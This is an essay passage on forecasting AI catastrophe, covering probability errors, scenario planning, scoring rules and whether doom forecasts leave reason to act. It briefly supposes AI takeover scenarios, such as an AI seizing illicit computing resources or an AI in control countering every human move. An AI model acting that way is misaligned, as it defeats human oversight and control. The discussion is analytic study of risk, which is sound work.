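Forecasters can make the opposite mistake when they add probabilities instead of multiplying them. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes someone who lists many routes to an outcome and slightly overestimates each one. Suppose ten mutually exclusive routes each have a true probability of 2%, for a total of 20%. A forecaster who gives each of them 5%, which sounds just as modest, would get a total of 50%.

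According to the post, people rarely write such sums down. More often they call a case "disjunctive", as Soares did in his title, and leave the overestimate implicit. Such an argument isn't wrong just because it has many branches. The critic still has to show that some branches are less likely than the forecaster supposes.

Adding the probabilities also requires that at most one of the routes can happen. If five routes each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 50% if they exclude one another, 41% if they are independent, and 10% if they share a cause and always occur together. Readers therefore cannot infer much about the total risk from a long list of dangers until the forecaster explains how they are related.

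A forecaster can partly check her estimates by calculating the probabilities of both catastrophe and survival. Suppose she gives each of the four layers a 50% chance, so she gets a 6.25% chance of catastrophe. She then gives each of Soares's fifteen conditions an 80% chance and treats them as independent, so she gets a 3.5% chance of survival. If both lists are accurate, the two results should add up to 100%, but they total less than 10%. At least one list must include unnecessary steps, or some of her probabilities must be far too close to 50%.

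### The layers in late 2026

Continued progress has made a technical plateau less likely. The OpenAI model that refuted the 80-year-old geometry conjecture evidently could sustain a long chain of reasoning, though defenders of the plateau idea used to argue that larger language models would never learn to plan. Each new ability rules out a plateau at any lower level. AI might still stall before it could defeat humanity, but the range in which it could do so is shrinking.

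Cultural plateau is harder to judge. Cappelen and colleagues quote a 2024 interview in which Dario Amodei said that industries will yield to the state in an emergency, but that with AI there was so far only "a line on a graph". Proposed laws and voluntary delays by companies suggest that more people with power now consider the danger real, which a ban would first require. But proposed laws don't yet restrict anyone, and a law requiring companies to test their models would still let them build more powerful ones. To count as a cultural plateau, a ban would also have to cover every country and last for thousands of years.

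When a company delays a model, it mainly gives people more time for alignment and oversight. Soares said in his exchange with Carlsmith that most of his probability of survival came from having more time than he expected, and that he would give much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070. A pause of weeks or months at one company would help far less than that delay of decades, particularly if its rivals carry on.

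A serious accident might do more than either. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents are one of the more plausible routes to a ban, and point to the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships. Soares expects governments to waste any such warning, as he thinks they did with the pandemic. He also doubts there will be much time between when an AI can do enormous damage and when it can kill everyone. Carlsmith, by contrast, would expect research bans and perhaps threats to bomb large computing centres if an AI killed 50 million people and the world barely regained control.

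These developments partly offset one another. If the paper's pessimist lowers the chance of a technical plateau from 10% to 2%, her probability of destruction rises from 65.6% to about 71%. If she also raises the chance of a lasting ban from 10% to 20%, that probability falls to about 64%, slightly below where it started.

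## How a forecaster can state that all paths may end alike

In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell wanted to warn their managers that oil prices would rise steeply no matter how events unfolded. They didn't know when the rise would come, how large it would be or how governments would react. A forecaster who suspects that very different futures all lead to AI catastrophe has a similar problem, because she has to describe the outcome without claiming to know how it will come about.

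### What scenarios can show

In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985), the economist who led Shell's planners, explains that their method separated "predetermined elements" from uncertainties. A predetermined element is an event that has already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows the river can predict a flood at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later and at Benares two days after that.

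Wack's team studied the oil-exporting countries one by one and found none that had both plenty of oil and plenty of uses for the money. Saudi Arabia had the oil but could not usefully spend all the income, so it had reason to leave some in the ground. Indonesia needed the money but had far less oil. Demand was growing and spare capacity was running out.

By 1973, Wack regarded a steep rise in oil prices as predetermined. He thought only two developments could delay it, and he ruled out both: the discovery of oil reserves as large as the Middle East's in a country eager to spend the proceeds, and a seizure of the oilfields by the consuming countries. The oil embargo began that October.

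This is a good model for arguing that futures converge, because Wack named a cause they all shared and then looked for exceptions. But he was describing his own successful forecast, twelve years later. His earlier scenarios had put the disruption in 1975, and prices collapsed in the 1980s, so the predetermined event he correctly identified was a rise in the 1970s, not a permanent change.

In *Pre-determined elements in the business environment*, Burt and Wright trace pre-determined elements to the underlying structure of a system and complain that planners pay little attention to them. The published methods for training large AI models are a plausible example, since nobody can unpublish them. Whether governments will sign a treaty, by contrast, is uncertain.

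In three of Wack's six 1972 scenarios, the world avoided an oil crisis, but he didn't believe in any of those three. Counting the endings would have put the chance of a crisis at 50%, which was not his view, because he did not intend the scenarios as a sample of what might happen. He called one of the three the "three-miracles" scenario. It required large discoveries in every oil region at once, although Shell's staff gave each region only a 30% chance. It also required producers to pump as much as consumers wanted, and no war or accident to interrupt supply. Wack included it so that managers who expected business as usual would see what they were assuming.

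Harvard Business Review (2013) similarly notes that Shell's kind of scenario planning was never really about predicting the future. More recent AI scenarios are also designed. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, builds five scenarios mainly from two variables: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor or several control it. Its writers also chose to give each scenario two endings.

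A planner can divide all futures into exhaustive categories, such as those with fast progress and those without it, but a story about one future in a category doesn't show how the others in it end. If all ten endings were disasters, the set would show that disaster is compatible with ten sets of assumptions. To show that all futures end badly, its writers would need an argument that covers the futures they didn't describe, as Wack had for oil.

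*AI 2027* has two endings, which depend on a decision in late 2027. If the companies race, humanity dies out, and if they slow down, people keep control of AI. *AI 2027* warns that the slowdown ending rests on optimistic technical assumptions and doesn't recommend much of what happens in it. A commentator in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* considers the race ending the only realistic one, because the other contains "wildly optimistic miracles". If *AI 2027* had left out the slowdown ending for that reason, every remaining scenario would have ended in extinction, but the world would have been no more dangerous.

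The writers' later statements show how little a scenario reveals about their probabilities. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers, gave mid-2028 as his median date for an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. Three months earlier, his median had been late 2029. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. A median is the date by which someone thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. It leaves half of the probability for later dates, which a story with a fixed calendar can't show.

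In July 2026 the AI Futures Project also published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which calls for a verified slowdown by the United States and China so that development takes perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's writers, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the world was on track for a "really scary status quo". Like Soares's proposal for a halt, the plan makes sense only if some futures avoid catastrophe.

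### Two forecasters with the same p(doom)

If scenarios can't express how likely it is that all futures fail, a single probability might seem to be the obvious replacement. But it leaves out the same thing. Suppose two forecasters consider only futures in which someone builds a superintelligence. Forecaster A thinks the world could be one of three kinds:

- She has a credence of 0.25 that alignment is so hard that the chance of catastrophe is 0.99.
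- She has a credence of 0.35 that the difficulty is moderate and the chance is 0.40.
- She has a credence of 0.40 that alignment is fairly easy and the chance is 0.05.

Forecaster A's p(doom) is 0.25 × 0.99 + 0.35 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.05, or about 0.41. Forecaster B is sure that the chance is 0.41. They would give the same answer in a survey, but only A takes seriously the possibility that nearly all futures fail. B is certain that 59% of futures, weighted by their chances, go well.

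New evidence also affects them differently. Suppose researchers test whether today's safety training still works on a much more capable model. A gives it a 90% chance of failing if alignment is very hard, 50% if it is moderately hard and 10% if it is easy. If the training fails, her credence that alignment is very hard rises from 25% to 51%, and her p(doom) rises to 67%. If it works, her p(doom) falls to 20%. B's p(doom) stays the same either way, because the test can only reveal a fact that was already true, and B believes she already knows all such facts that matter.

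| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| p(doom) now | 41% | 41% |
| Probability that ten separate futures all fail | 23% | 0.01% |
| p(doom) if the safety training fails the test | 67% | 41% |
| p(doom) if it passes | 20% | 41% |

B can still change her mind when an event changes the chance itself. Perhaps she thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the leading company gives its safety researchers several extra years and 72% if it doesn't, and she regards the company's decision as a toss-up. She will change her forecast a lot when the company decides. A would change hers less if she thought that a few extra years hardly matter when alignment is very hard.

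Even in A's worst case, 1% of the futures by weight avoid catastrophe, so she hasn't yet said that *every* future may fail. If she thinks there might be no exceptions, she needs to give that hypothesis its own credence.

### A survey that tried to measure the spread

In the 2022 essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates tried to replace a single probability of AI catastrophe with a distribution, using the method that Sandberg and colleagues had applied to the Fermi paradox. Forty-two people from online communities interested in AI risk answered questions based on Carlsmith's six steps to catastrophe, with the first step changed to assume that someone invents AGI. Multiplying their average answers gave an 18.7% probability of catastrophe.

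A computer then picked one person's answer for each step at random, multiplied the six answers together and repeated this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3% in just over half of these simulated forecasts and at least 50% in about 5% of them. A high answer at one step cannot make up for a low answer at another. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and an answer of 100% at the last step leaves the result at 1.3%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world and gave a headline figure of 1.6%.

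Readers of the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, objected to how Bates summarised the 5,000 results. The 1.6% figure was the geometric mean of the odds, found by multiplying the odds together and taking a root, so a few tiny values pull it down sharply. The ordinary average was 9.65%. One reader asked what to do about a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose, when you think your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The ordinary average is 25%, so you would gain $5 on average by taking the bet. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, so you would refuse it.

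The readers were right to use the ordinary average, weighted by credence, as with the ten Earths. Bates replied that a geometric mean can be reasonable for pooling different people's opinions, but thought the choice of average mattered less than the distribution. Leaving out the most extreme answers, as someone suggested, raised the headline figure to about 7%, so the original figure depended heavily on a few very optimistic respondents.

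The distribution is also flawed because the simulation drew each answer from a different person. Someone who is pessimistic about one step tends to be pessimistic about the next, so mixing answers treated the steps as more independent than the respondents did. One reader noticed that the respondents' own answers tended to multiply to higher totals than the mixed ones.

The most serious problem is that the survey asked for one number per step. A reader imagined one respondent who is sure that a coin toss in 2040 will decide whether humanity survives, and another who thinks alignment is either very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance. They differ in the same way as B and A, but both would answer 50%, so the survey can't distinguish them. The spread in Bates's results shows how much 42 people disagreed, which need not match anyone's uncertainty about the world.

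Bates's best defence of distributions was the example of a house with a 10% risk of fire each year. A builder says that any house wired by a certain Smith has a 50% risk, and any other house 1%. For this to agree with the 10% figure, there must be about an 18% chance that Smith wired the house. A single fire would raise that chance to 92%. The owner of a 1% house needs to do almost nothing, while the owner of a 50% house should rewire it or move out. Neither should act as if the risk were 10%, so it is worth some trouble to find out who did the wiring.

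One reader doubted that houses or AI have objective chances and thought the levels should be combined into one number. One number is enough for a single bet, but A's three kinds of world still affect how she learns.

Another reader pointed out that the same 10% risk could come from many spreads. It could be an even split between 9.9% and 10.1%, an even split between 1% and 19%, or a 10% credence in a risk of 99.1% and a 90% credence in a risk of 0.1%. The appropriate spread depends on which facts the forecaster holds fixed. The house has a 1% or a 50% risk if we hold the wiring fixed, but a 0% or 100% risk if we also hold fixed every spark that will ever fly. A forecaster who publishes a spread of chances therefore has to name the unknown facts that separate her groups of worlds.

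### Certainty and scoring

Bates also changed every answer of 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%, because 100% corresponds to infinite odds. As a result, someone who answered 99.9% counted as more certain than someone who answered 100%.

The adjustment follows Cromwell's rule, which the statistician Dennis Lindley named after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that they might be mistaken. Under the rule, forecasters give probabilities of 0 and 1 only to statements that are logically false or true. In Bayes' theorem, new evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by some factor. If the odds are infinite or zero, no finite factor can change them, so a forecaster who starts at 100% could never learn that she was wrong.

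A forecaster can take inevitability seriously without breaking the rule. "Every possible future ends in catastrophe" is a hypothesis about the world, and she can give it a credence of 5% or 60%. Given that hypothesis, the chance of catastrophe is 1, but she breaks the rule only if her credence in the hypothesis itself is also 1.

Cromwell's rule also doesn't specify how far above zero a probability should be, and even a credence of one in a trillion satisfies it. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on Thorstad's blog Reflective Altruism, criticises people who give a strong and implausible claim a "nontrivial" probability, such as 1%, without offering new evidence for it. So merely saying that nothing is certain doesn't justify a pessimist's 5% credence in inevitable doom or an optimist's 5% credence in a miraculous rescue.

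Scoring rules give a more practical reason to avoid 100%. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's penalty is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability she gave to what happened. Over many forecasts, forecasters do best under this rule by reporting what they believe.

| Forecast of catastrophe | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 41% | 0.89 | 0.53 |
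| 95% | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 0 | unlimited |

Under the logarithmic scoring rule, raising a forecast from 99.9% to 100% reduces the forecaster's penalty by 0.001 if she is right but makes it infinite if she is wrong, and no number of later successes could offset that. Some other rules are more lenient. The Brier score squares the error, so the penalty is 1 for a wrong forecast of 100% and 0.998 for a wrong forecast of 99.9%.

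For extinction, though, nobody would be left to record the scores in the middle column of the table. Suppose 100 civilisations each face a 90% chance of extinction by 2050, and in each one a pessimist puts the chance at 90% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. About 90 of the civilisations die out. People in the ten that survive see a penalty of 2.30 for the pessimist and 0.01 for the sceptic, so they conclude that the sceptic understood the danger better. But averaged over all 100 civilisations, the pessimist's penalty is 0.33 and the sceptic's is 4.15.

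A forecaster of extinction can therefore only lose points in any record that people will read, and the best possible forecast in such a record is 0%. A forecast without a date loses no points, since it can never turn out wrong. We shouldn't treat a pessimist's lack of confirmed predictions as evidence against her, but she can only build a reputation for accuracy on other, closely related questions.

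### Does the framework decide the number?

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay, argues that even an honest, ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power might not be able to learn much before a catastrophe. It calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific frameworks arrive at roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The risk of an asteroid strike is canonical because every new observation of an orbit pushes all the frameworks towards one answer. The essay argues that p(doom) is not canonical.

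In this argument, a framework is like a programming language, in which some explanations are short and others are long. A standard way to set an ideal reasoner's starting credences is to halve a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit needed to write it down. If a story of doom is ten bits shorter than a story of safety in one framework and ten bits longer in another, the starting odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of doom in the first and 1,000 to 1 against it in the second. The length of a program that translates between the two frameworks limits this gap, but the limit may be very large.

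Such gaps are harder than usual to close with evidence, because another year without a catastrophe fits the theory that superintelligence will kill everyone when it arrives just as well as the theory that it will be safe. If both theories predicted the year's events equally well, those events don't change the odds. The same event can even move two forecasters' estimates in opposite directions. When a new model finds many previously unknown security flaws, a pessimist may raise her estimate of the risk because she thinks AI's abilities are growing faster than people's control over them, while an optimist may lower his because he expects the warning to push governments to act.

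The essay also raises a problem with definitions. Humanity has permanently lost its potential if, after some date, it never recovers. No finite period of observation can confirm this, since a recovery might begin the next day, so any rule that gives an answer in finite time will misclassify some futures. That is true, but a forecaster can mostly avoid the problem by asking about extinction by a stated year, or about whether people still hold certain powers then.

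The argument about evidence is harder to avoid. One commenter objected by imagining a planet that no large meteor has ever hit, whose inhabitants see an object the size of our Moon heading straight for them. They have no past cases, but they know enough physics and geology to confidently predict their own extinction. The commenter thought that the world today likewise contains plenty of evidence about algorithms, economics and politics, and that a patient enough reasoner could use it to settle whether we are doomed.

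The essay's author accepted the point about the meteor, but replied that everyone on that planet agrees on how impacts work. In the debate about AI, people dispute the mechanism, and more data helps only if the rival theories predict different data.

This reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the theories about AI make the same predictions. The argument depends on that claim, which the essay only assumes. Pessimists and optimists do seem to make different predictions about how well safety training will carry over to more capable models, or how governments will react to a serious accident. A theory that its supporters adjust after each surprise can fit everything, but each adjustment makes it longer, which counts against it by the essay's own standard. The argument gives good reason to distrust a p(doom) stated to two decimal places, but much less reason to think that evidence can never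 move a sensible person from 99% to 50%, or the other way.

The essay proposes that rivals agree in advance on precursors, observable events that would come before a catastrophe, and on which direction each event should shift their views. Its example is an AI system that acquires $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. Similarly, Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares p(doom) with the fatality rate of COVID-19 and recommends that researchers instead estimate more immediate quantities, as doctors did with hospitalisation rates. For AI, these include the failure rates of current alignment techniques and the conditions in which models deceive people.

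Suppose a pessimist has 90% credence in a high-risk theory and an optimist has 10%. They agree that a certain precursor has an 80% chance of appearing by 2029 if the theory is true and 20% if it is false. If it appears, their credences rise to 97% and 31%. If it doesn't, they fall to 69% and 3%. Either way, the gap shrinks from 80 percentage points to about 67. Several such results, all favoring the same side, would bring them much closer.

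But people have struggled to agree on good precursors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an attempt with 22 forecasters and experts. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptical group gave 0.12%. They spent weeks looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds, but neither group moved far towards the other. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would close only about a twentieth of the gap, on average. Anyone who expects the first clear warning just before the catastrophe also won't be reassured when a precursor doesn't appear.

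### Surveys and a map of the disagreement

Surveys of experts collect single numbers, so they don't show how many respondents resemble A or B. The results also depend on the wording and on who answers. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their median probability of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Oddly, the higher figure came from a narrower question, which counted only cases caused by people's inability to control AI. In 2021, Bensinger surveyed people who worked on long-term AI risk. A reader of *Dissolving AI Risk* reports that all 44 who answered gave at least 1.9% and the typical answer was between 20% and 40%.

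Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* contrasts the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the risk of extinction below 0.01%, with Yampolskiy, who puts it above 99.99%. A group at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built the map as an online tree to try to show where such differences come from. Users choose the event and the number of years the forecast covers. At each fork, they divide their credence between two groups of worlds, and at the end of each branch they enter the probability of catastrophe in that group.

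The tree forks on whether AI makes the catastrophe more likely and whether the danger comes from one dominant AI or several. For a single AI, it also forks on whether the system understands the danger and whether it expects to cause the catastrophe or does so by mistake. Herrington's group had not thought much about powerful, well-meaning AIs making mistakes until it needed a branch for them in the tree.

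The most useful feature compares two users and calculates how much one user's total risk estimate would change if the other persuaded them on a single point. In one example, raising the risk with several AIs from 10% to 15% raises a user's total by 2.2 percentage points, because the user thinks that branch is 44% likely. Agreeing on one point can also move two people's totals further apart. If a pessimist is unusually hopeful about one branch and an optimist talks her out of that hope, her total risk estimate rises.

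Commenters complained that the tree leaves out the questions they considered most important, including whether governments will agree on a strong ban, how quickly AI will improve and how hard alignment is. These are the shared causes that would make many futures end alike. The tree's forks instead classify how a catastrophe happens. Users can enter a range for each probability, but the recommended setting treats the ranges as independent, so it can't represent the belief that if one branch is worse than expected, the others probably are too.

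### A sample forecast

A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by publishing more than one number. Suppose A expands her forecast as follows (the figures are invented).

The forecaster estimates the probability that, by the end of 2100, humans will be extinct or no group of people could take back control from AI even if everyone cooperated. Her forecast assumes that someone builds a superintelligence before 2060 with methods that descend from today's. She groups possible worlds by two unknown facts, how hard alignment is and how much time and skill it demands. She also reserves 10% for the possibility that she has misunderstood the whole problem, taking five percentage points from each of her two more hopeful groups.

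| If the condition is met | Credence | Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can make a superintelligence safe, and every future fails | 5% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Alignment is possible but needs far more time than anyone will have | 20% | 98% | 19.6% |
| The outcome depends on decisions that people have yet to make | 30% | 40% | 12.0% |
| Ordinary methods nearly always work | 35% | 5% | 1.8% |
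| None of these descriptions is right | 10% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 41% |

The 30% in the row for error is little more than a guess. If she replaced it with 0% or 100%, the total would be 38% or 48%, so she can also report that range. The first row needs the words "every future fails" alongside the 100%, because a 100% chance still allows exceptions with a probability of zero.

She then gives an 80% probability that the condition will be met. If it isn't, she thinks there is still a 5% chance of catastrophe from less capable AI, for example through a war between automated armies. Her overall probability is 0.80 × 0.41 + 0.20 × 0.05, or about 34%.

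Finally, she commits to a test that people can score before any catastrophe. By the end of 2028, independent auditors will check whether the safety training of 2026 still works on a much more capable model. She puts the probability that the training fails at 90% in the worlds of the first two rows, 50% in the third and fifth, and 10% in the fourth, or 46% overall. If it fails, her conditional p(doom) will rise from 41% to 65%, and her credence that every such future ends in catastrophe from 5% to 10%. If it works, they will fall to 21% and 1%.

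## Whether an unavoidable catastrophe leaves any reason to act

People who warn of a danger normally assume that it can still be avoided. Those who forecast unavoidable catastrophe and then campaign for a treaty therefore seem to contradict themselves, because the campaign can work only if the forecast is wrong. Philosophers have argued about a version of this problem for more than 2,000 years.

### The idle argument

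In *On Fate*, which the Logic Museum publishes in Latin and English, the Roman statesman Cicero sets out the "idle argument". It got its name because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. A sick person is wondering whether to call a doctor:

1. If fate has decided that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If fate has decided that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
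3. Fate has decided one or the other.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero notes that the argument can be made without assuming fate, only that "you will recover" has always been true or always been false.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that fate governs everything, but he rejected the argument because of the words "whether or not". If Laius is fated to have a son, it doesn't follow that he will have one whether or not he sleeps with a woman, just as Milo can't be fated to wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. Likewise, if the patient recovers because she calls the doctor, both the call and the recovery are fated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* adds that even if earlier causes guarantee her recovery, it can still be true that she would die without treatment.

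Chrysippus accepted that some outcomes happen whatever anyone does. Cicero's example is that Socrates will die on a certain day. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, considers this a poor choice because the date depends on what Socrates does. A better example is that Socrates will die at some time. Similarly, humanity may be bound to die out eventually, but whether AI kills everyone in 2045 could depend on thousands of decisions.

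Meyer, in *Fatalism as a Metaphysical Thesis*, discusses a fatalist argument that was popular in London during the Second World War. It held that either a bomb will kill you, in which case your precautions will fail, or it won't, in which case you don't need them. Meyer replies that "won't isn't can't". Someone may die because she took no precautions, or survive because she went to a shelter. The argument that AI safety research must be either useless or unnecessary makes the same mistake, since humanity might survive only because of the research.

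### Fatalism, determinism and inevitability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* describes fatalism as the view that some or all events will happen "no matter what we do". Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. An inevitable event, as defined earlier, happens in every possible future. Fatalism, determinism and inevitability are not always true together, though people often treat them as the same.

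The philosopher Carneades argued that if determinism is true, and earlier causes make everything necessary, then nothing is in our power, including whether to call the doctor. Whether he was right depends on what "can" means, and Meyer contrasts two readings. On the first, people can do only what the past and the laws of nature allow. On the second, which comes from David Hume, a person can do something if she would do it had she decided to. Hume's reading is more useful to someone making a decision, because she doesn't yet know what she will decide.

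| Case | Do earlier causes guarantee it? | Does it happen in every possible future? | Could people prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a deterministic world, governments ignore a warning and AI kills everyone | Yes | Yes, because there is only one | Yes, in Hume's sense |
| A random event that nobody can influence leads to catastrophe | No | No | No |
| An AI already in control can counter every move | Perhaps | Yes | No |

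In the second case, a different random event would have saved everyone, but, as Meyer puts it, "luck isn't prevention". He illustrates the third case with a pug on a leash. The pug has some freedom, but its owner wins any contest between them without being all-powerful.

A tree of possible futures in which every path ends in catastrophe is a reason to give up on prevention only if it has a branch for everything people could choose to do. In a deterministic world, the tree of physically possible histories has no branch for a treaty that governments never sign, even if they would have signed it had they decided to. Someone choosing a policy should add that branch, whether or not determinism is true.

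Even if every available choice led to catastrophe, some choices could still be better than others. In the earlier example with three paths, the treaty that eventually collapsed delayed extinction from 2030 to 2045. For eight billion people, 15 more years would be about 120 billion years of life. Doctors similarly treat patients to give them more time, even though every patient eventually dies.

### Would malaria nets do more good?

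Soares thought physics had probably settled the outcome overwhelmingly one way or the other, perhaps by a factor of about 2⁷⁵. In their debate about quantum branches, Matolcsi asked Soares why he worked on AI safety at all if that was true.

Quantum events over fifty years could have led to a sibling being born instead of Soares. If those events can change the chance of success by at most 2⁻⁷⁵, Soares's life's work can't change it by more than that. By contrast, it is fairly easy to calculate how many lives malaria bed nets save.

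Matolcsi allowed that a tiny chance might be enough if the stakes were astronomical. Based on illness and scandals, he estimated that a year of Soares's work could change the chance of survival by at most about 2⁻⁶². If survival would lead to 10²⁴ future lives, that year could save about 217,000 lives on average. But if Soares's figure were 2⁻¹⁰⁰ instead of 2⁻⁷⁵, the limit would fall to about 2⁻⁸⁷ and the year would save less than a hundredth of a life on average, in which case Matolcsi thought Soares should work on malaria.

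Soares first replied that it doesn't matter how settled the outcome is. Someone in a deterministic universe who didn't know whether they would live or die would have no reason to give up just because the outcome was fixed. Soares didn't know how readily the public would respond to arguments about AI, or how sensibly governments would react if public opinion changed.

This is a good answer to the idle argument, but Matolcsi made a different argument. He accepted that Soares could be uncertain about a settled outcome and asked how much Soares's work could change it. Uncertainty about an outcome isn't enough to make effort worthwhile. A student waiting for an exam result doesn't know whether she has passed, but studying tonight won't change her mark.

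In his other, better reply, Soares agreed that his choices are meaningful because of the worlds where they affect humanity's chances of survival. If humanity is doomed or safe whatever he does, his work on AI can't affect survival, so the case for that work depends on the remaining possibilities.

Suppose a researcher has 45% credence that humanity is doomed whatever she does, 45% that it is safe whatever she does, and 10% that the outcome is close enough for her work to affect it. In that last case, her career would raise the chance of survival by 1 in 10 million. Averaged over all three cases, it would raise the chance by 1 in 100 million, which for eight billion people means saving 80 lives on average. If $5,000 spent on malaria nets saves one life, she would have to donate $400,000 to save as many. But if her career would raise the chance in the close case by only 1 in a billion, it would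 save 0.8 of a life on average, fewer than $5,000 worth of nets would.

Soares's reply shows that someone nearly certain of doom can have good reason to work on AI safety. It doesn't show that this work does more good than malaria nets. To show that, he would need to estimate how likely a close contest is and how much he could affect it. He would also have to decide how much to value future generations, whose numbers could outweigh every other factor.

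People's work can also settle the outcome. Suppose 10,000 people campaign for a treaty that needs only 5,000 campaigners to succeed, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of dropping out because of illness or an accident. The chance that more than half of them drop out is far below 2⁻⁷⁵. The treaty succeeds in practically every branch, but it would have failed if the campaigners had all decided the outcome was settled and stopped.

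One commenter in the debate similarly compared alignment work to voting, where many people together can matter even if one person can't. Matolcsi's objection still applies to each individual campaigner, since the treaty would almost certainly succeed without her. Decision theorists disagree about whether she should consider only what she can change alone or also what people who reason like her can achieve together. Matolcsi thought it would be inconsistent for Soares to rely on the second approach, because Soares had dismissed a similar link between people's decisions when the two discussed rescue by survivors in other branches.

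### Making progress when the odds are tiny

Someone may accept that raising humanity's chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% is worthwhile and still struggle to feel motivated. In his "Death with Dignity" post, published on April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky suggested that people stop focusing their emotions on survival, which he thought they almost certainly wouldn't achieve, and instead try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival, so anything that makes survival more likely adds dignity. He was therefore not recommending that anyone give up.

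The odds of survival are the probability of survival divided by the probability of failure. Log-odds are the logarithm of these odds. If the logarithm has base 2, doubling the odds always adds one unit, called a bit.

| Chance of survival | After adding one bit | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

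If the chance of survival is 0.1%, adding one bit, which doubles the odds, hardly changes it. Adding ten bits multiplies the odds by 1,024 and raises the chance to about 51%. Projects that each look useless could therefore save humanity together, but Yudkowsky warned people not to expect this. He predicted that a handful of projects would add a few bits, more bad news would arrive, and everyone would die.

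Yudkowsky also wanted to discourage wishful thinking. When a problem looks hopeless, people are tempted to assume that one of the difficulties doesn't exist, because they are doomed if it does. Then they meet another difficulty and do the same. If a plan depends on three independent assumptions like this, each with a 20% chance of being true, it applies in only 0.8% of cases. He thought that if humanity survived, it would be because people had kept working on the problem as it really was, and were ready when something unexpectedly went well. He also opposed lying and desperate violations of ethics, which he expected to fail and to make cooperation harder.

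Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts this strategy but finds its name depressing, because it makes him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. His alternative, "play to your outs", comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind should work out which cards could still win her the game, known as her "outs", and plan for one of them to turn up, rather than just try to limit her losses.

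Unlike in a card game, nobody has a list of the outs for AI, so Ladish thinks that playing to one's outs may mostly involve looking for them, for example by searching for new alignment methods, talented researchers or policies that would give people more time. He considers it reasonable to work on one necessary part of a plan even if the other parts are unlikely to succeed. But he rejects treating the least bad idea as a real out when there is no good reason to think it could work.

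*A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* describes Ladish's approach as mostly fine but warns that it could still lead people into fantasy plans. It might also encourage them to seek a complete route to success when a partial improvement, such as better tools for understanding AI, is more realistic. A reviewer gave the example of a Magic player who needs a 10% event followed by an independent 30% event, which gives her a 3% chance of winning. She can calculate these chances from the cards in her deck, but people planning for AI have to guess theirs, so they can more easily fool themselves.

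Ladish and Yudkowsky recommend the same strategy, but averaging log-odds can lead to bad choices. Suppose a donor has 90% credence that humanity's chance of survival is 0.1%, and 10% credence that it is 50%. Project X would add one bit only in the first case, and project Y only in the second. X adds 0.9 bits on average and Y adds 0.1, so X looks better. But X raises the overall probability of survival by only 0.09 percentage points, while Y raises it by 1.67.

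A donor who wants humanity to survive should choose Y. This fits Soares's view that the worlds sensitive to our choices matter most. She gives the hopeful case only the 10% credence she thinks it deserves, so her choice isn't wishful thinking. She can still use log-odds if she averages the probabilities and then converts the average. The project that adds the most bits will then also make survival most likely.

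### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also affect whether the event happens. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, traces the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" to the sociologist Robert Merton, who introduced it in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to make it true. In Merton's example, customers believe a healthy bank is failing and withdraw their money, which makes it fail. Biggs adds that at least some of the people involved must misunderstand what happened. The customers think the collapse proves they were right, when their withdrawals caused it.

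A prediction can be self-fulfilling, or it can be what Merton called a "suicidal prophecy", which people make false because they believe it. Forecasts of AI catastrophe could be either. If two governments each believe that the other will never stop developing AI, both may race, and each will take the other's behaviour as proof that it was right. But a frightening forecast might also persuade them to sign a treaty.

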